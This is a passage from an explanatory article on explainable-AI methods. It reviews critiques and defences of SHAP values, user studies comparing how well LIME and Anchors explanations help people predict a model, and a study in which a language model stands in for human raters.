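| an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute value than a relevant one | 61.7% |
| a relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.9% |
| an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute value of all | 1.9% |

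These shares overstate the risk for a single explanation, because each function has 16 cases and is counted if even one of them is bad. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at most a tenth of the roughly one million cases, and had the largest value in about one in 630. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of variables. The rate in trained models may differ, since most of the functions counted here look nothing like a credit model.

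#### The replies

One reply is that the examples depend on how relevance is defined. In the two-feature model, x₂ matters a great deal when x₁ = 0, and SHAP's average includes cases where x₁ is not yet known. On this view, SHAP values correctly describe average outputs, but the critics judge them by which features guarantee a prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that SHAP would still fail if relevance were defined by the smallest sufficient sets of features, instead of by sufficient sets from which no feature can be removed. It adds that the values do not track which features would have to change to get a different prediction.

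Both sides can be right. The examples refute the common reading that a value of zero means a feature "played no part" and that the largest value marks the deciding feature, but they do not show that Shapley values are miscalculated or useless. B's debt is a mild case, since it gets 0.10 even though income alone is enough for the refusal.

The critics themselves have moved towards repairing the method. According to *The Explanation Game*, the flaws come solely from the value function. The replacement stops averaging outputs and asks whether the known features are sufficient, so that v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. The Shapley formula stays the same. In the two-feature example, x₁ now gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. For the loan applicants, the corrected scores are:

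| Applicant | SHAP values (income, debt) | Corrected scores (income, debt) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| B | −0.30, 0.10 | 1, 0 |
| C | −0.10, −0.10 | 0.5, 0.5 |

B's scores now put all the weight on income. A and C get the same scores, even though A needs both conditions for approval and C fails both. The scores also no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so they cannot replace SHAP for someone who wants to know what moved a prediction.

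*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) outlines a simple change to the SHAP software that corrects some of the problems. It is still difficult to decide what counts as the same prediction when the output is a number. If a risk score changes with every feature, only the full set of features guarantees the exact score, so all of them get equal credit. Allowing a tolerance around the score avoids this, but the size of the tolerance then affects the result.

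### Do explanations help people predict the model?

If people understand a model better after seeing an explanation, they should be better at predicting its outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in the Anchors paper with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students predicted a model's outputs before seeing any explanation, after seeing one and after seeing two, and could answer "I don't know" if they were not very confident. The results for the two tabular datasets were:

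| Explanations seen | Correct when answering: adult, recidivism | Cases answered: adult, recidivism | Seconds per prediction: adult, recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55%, 83% | 80%, 64% | 30, 36 |
| one from LIME | 68%, 98% | 89%, 55% | 29, 25 |
| one anchor | 100%, 98% | 43%, 25% | 13, 14 |
| two from LIME | 90%, 73% | 79%, 63% | 38, 24 |
| two anchors | 87%, 96% | 62%, 45% | 11, 19 |

Anchors made people faster and more careful. On the adult data, students who saw one anchor made no mistakes but answered fewer than half the cases, while those who saw one LIME explanation answered nearly all the cases and got almost a third wrong. But after two explanations on the same data, LIME users were about as accurate as Anchors users and answered more cases. On the recidivism data, a second LIME explanation reduced accuracy from 98% to 73%, perhaps because the students then felt able to answer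 harder cases.

Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred anchors and 24 expected to be more precise with them. They were more precise with anchors on the recidivism data when given two explanations, but not on the adult data.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used a stricter design. Participants had to answer every time, so a narrow rule had no advantage from the cases it didn't cover. The cases were balanced by whether the model was right, so that people could not succeed just by knowing the true answer. Participants never saw an explanation of the case they had to predict, because an explanation can reveal the prediction. In one test, they studied explained examples and then predicted the model's output for new cases. In the other, they saw a case with its prediction and explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version.

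The study collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates. On tabular data, people were right about 71% of the time without explanations. LIME raised this by about 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 20. Anchors raised it by about 5 points, which could have been chance. On film reviews, neither method had a clear effect. Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict whether an explanation had helped them answer correctly.

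The two studies are compatible because Anchors helped people who could decline to answer, while LIME helped people who had to answer every time. An auditor who would rather have no prediction than a wrong one is closer to the first group, and a caseworker who has to tell every customer something is closer to the second. Neither study included SHAP. Both used small groups of students, so they provide little evidence about loan applicants.

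In the 2026 experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, people reviewing cases became more confident with SHAP explanations but no more accurate. The experiment measured the quality of people's own decisions, so it doesn't show whether SHAP helps them predict the model's output.

Some newer comparisons of all three methods contain no human judgements at all. Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *ProfileXAI*, describe a system that runs SHAP, LIME and Anchors on a case, selects one and has a language model turn its output into text for a machine-learning engineer, a medical specialist or a layperson. A language model playing the reader then scored the texts on seven survey items from 1 to 5, for 200 cases from each of two medical datasets:

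| Method | Simulated satisfaction: heart disease, thyroid cancer | Average number of features that matter in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.9, 4.1 | 8.6, 7.6 |
| LIME | 3.7, 3.9 | 4.2, 5.2 |
| Anchors | 3.7, 3.8 | 3.5, 4.5 |

SHAP's lead of about 0.2 points is not evidence that patients or doctors prefer it, let alone understand it better. The scores also depend on how well the language model wrote each text, so they are not ratings of the SHAP values, LIME coefficients or anchors alone. Corrales and colleagues plan to repeat the assessment with human participants.
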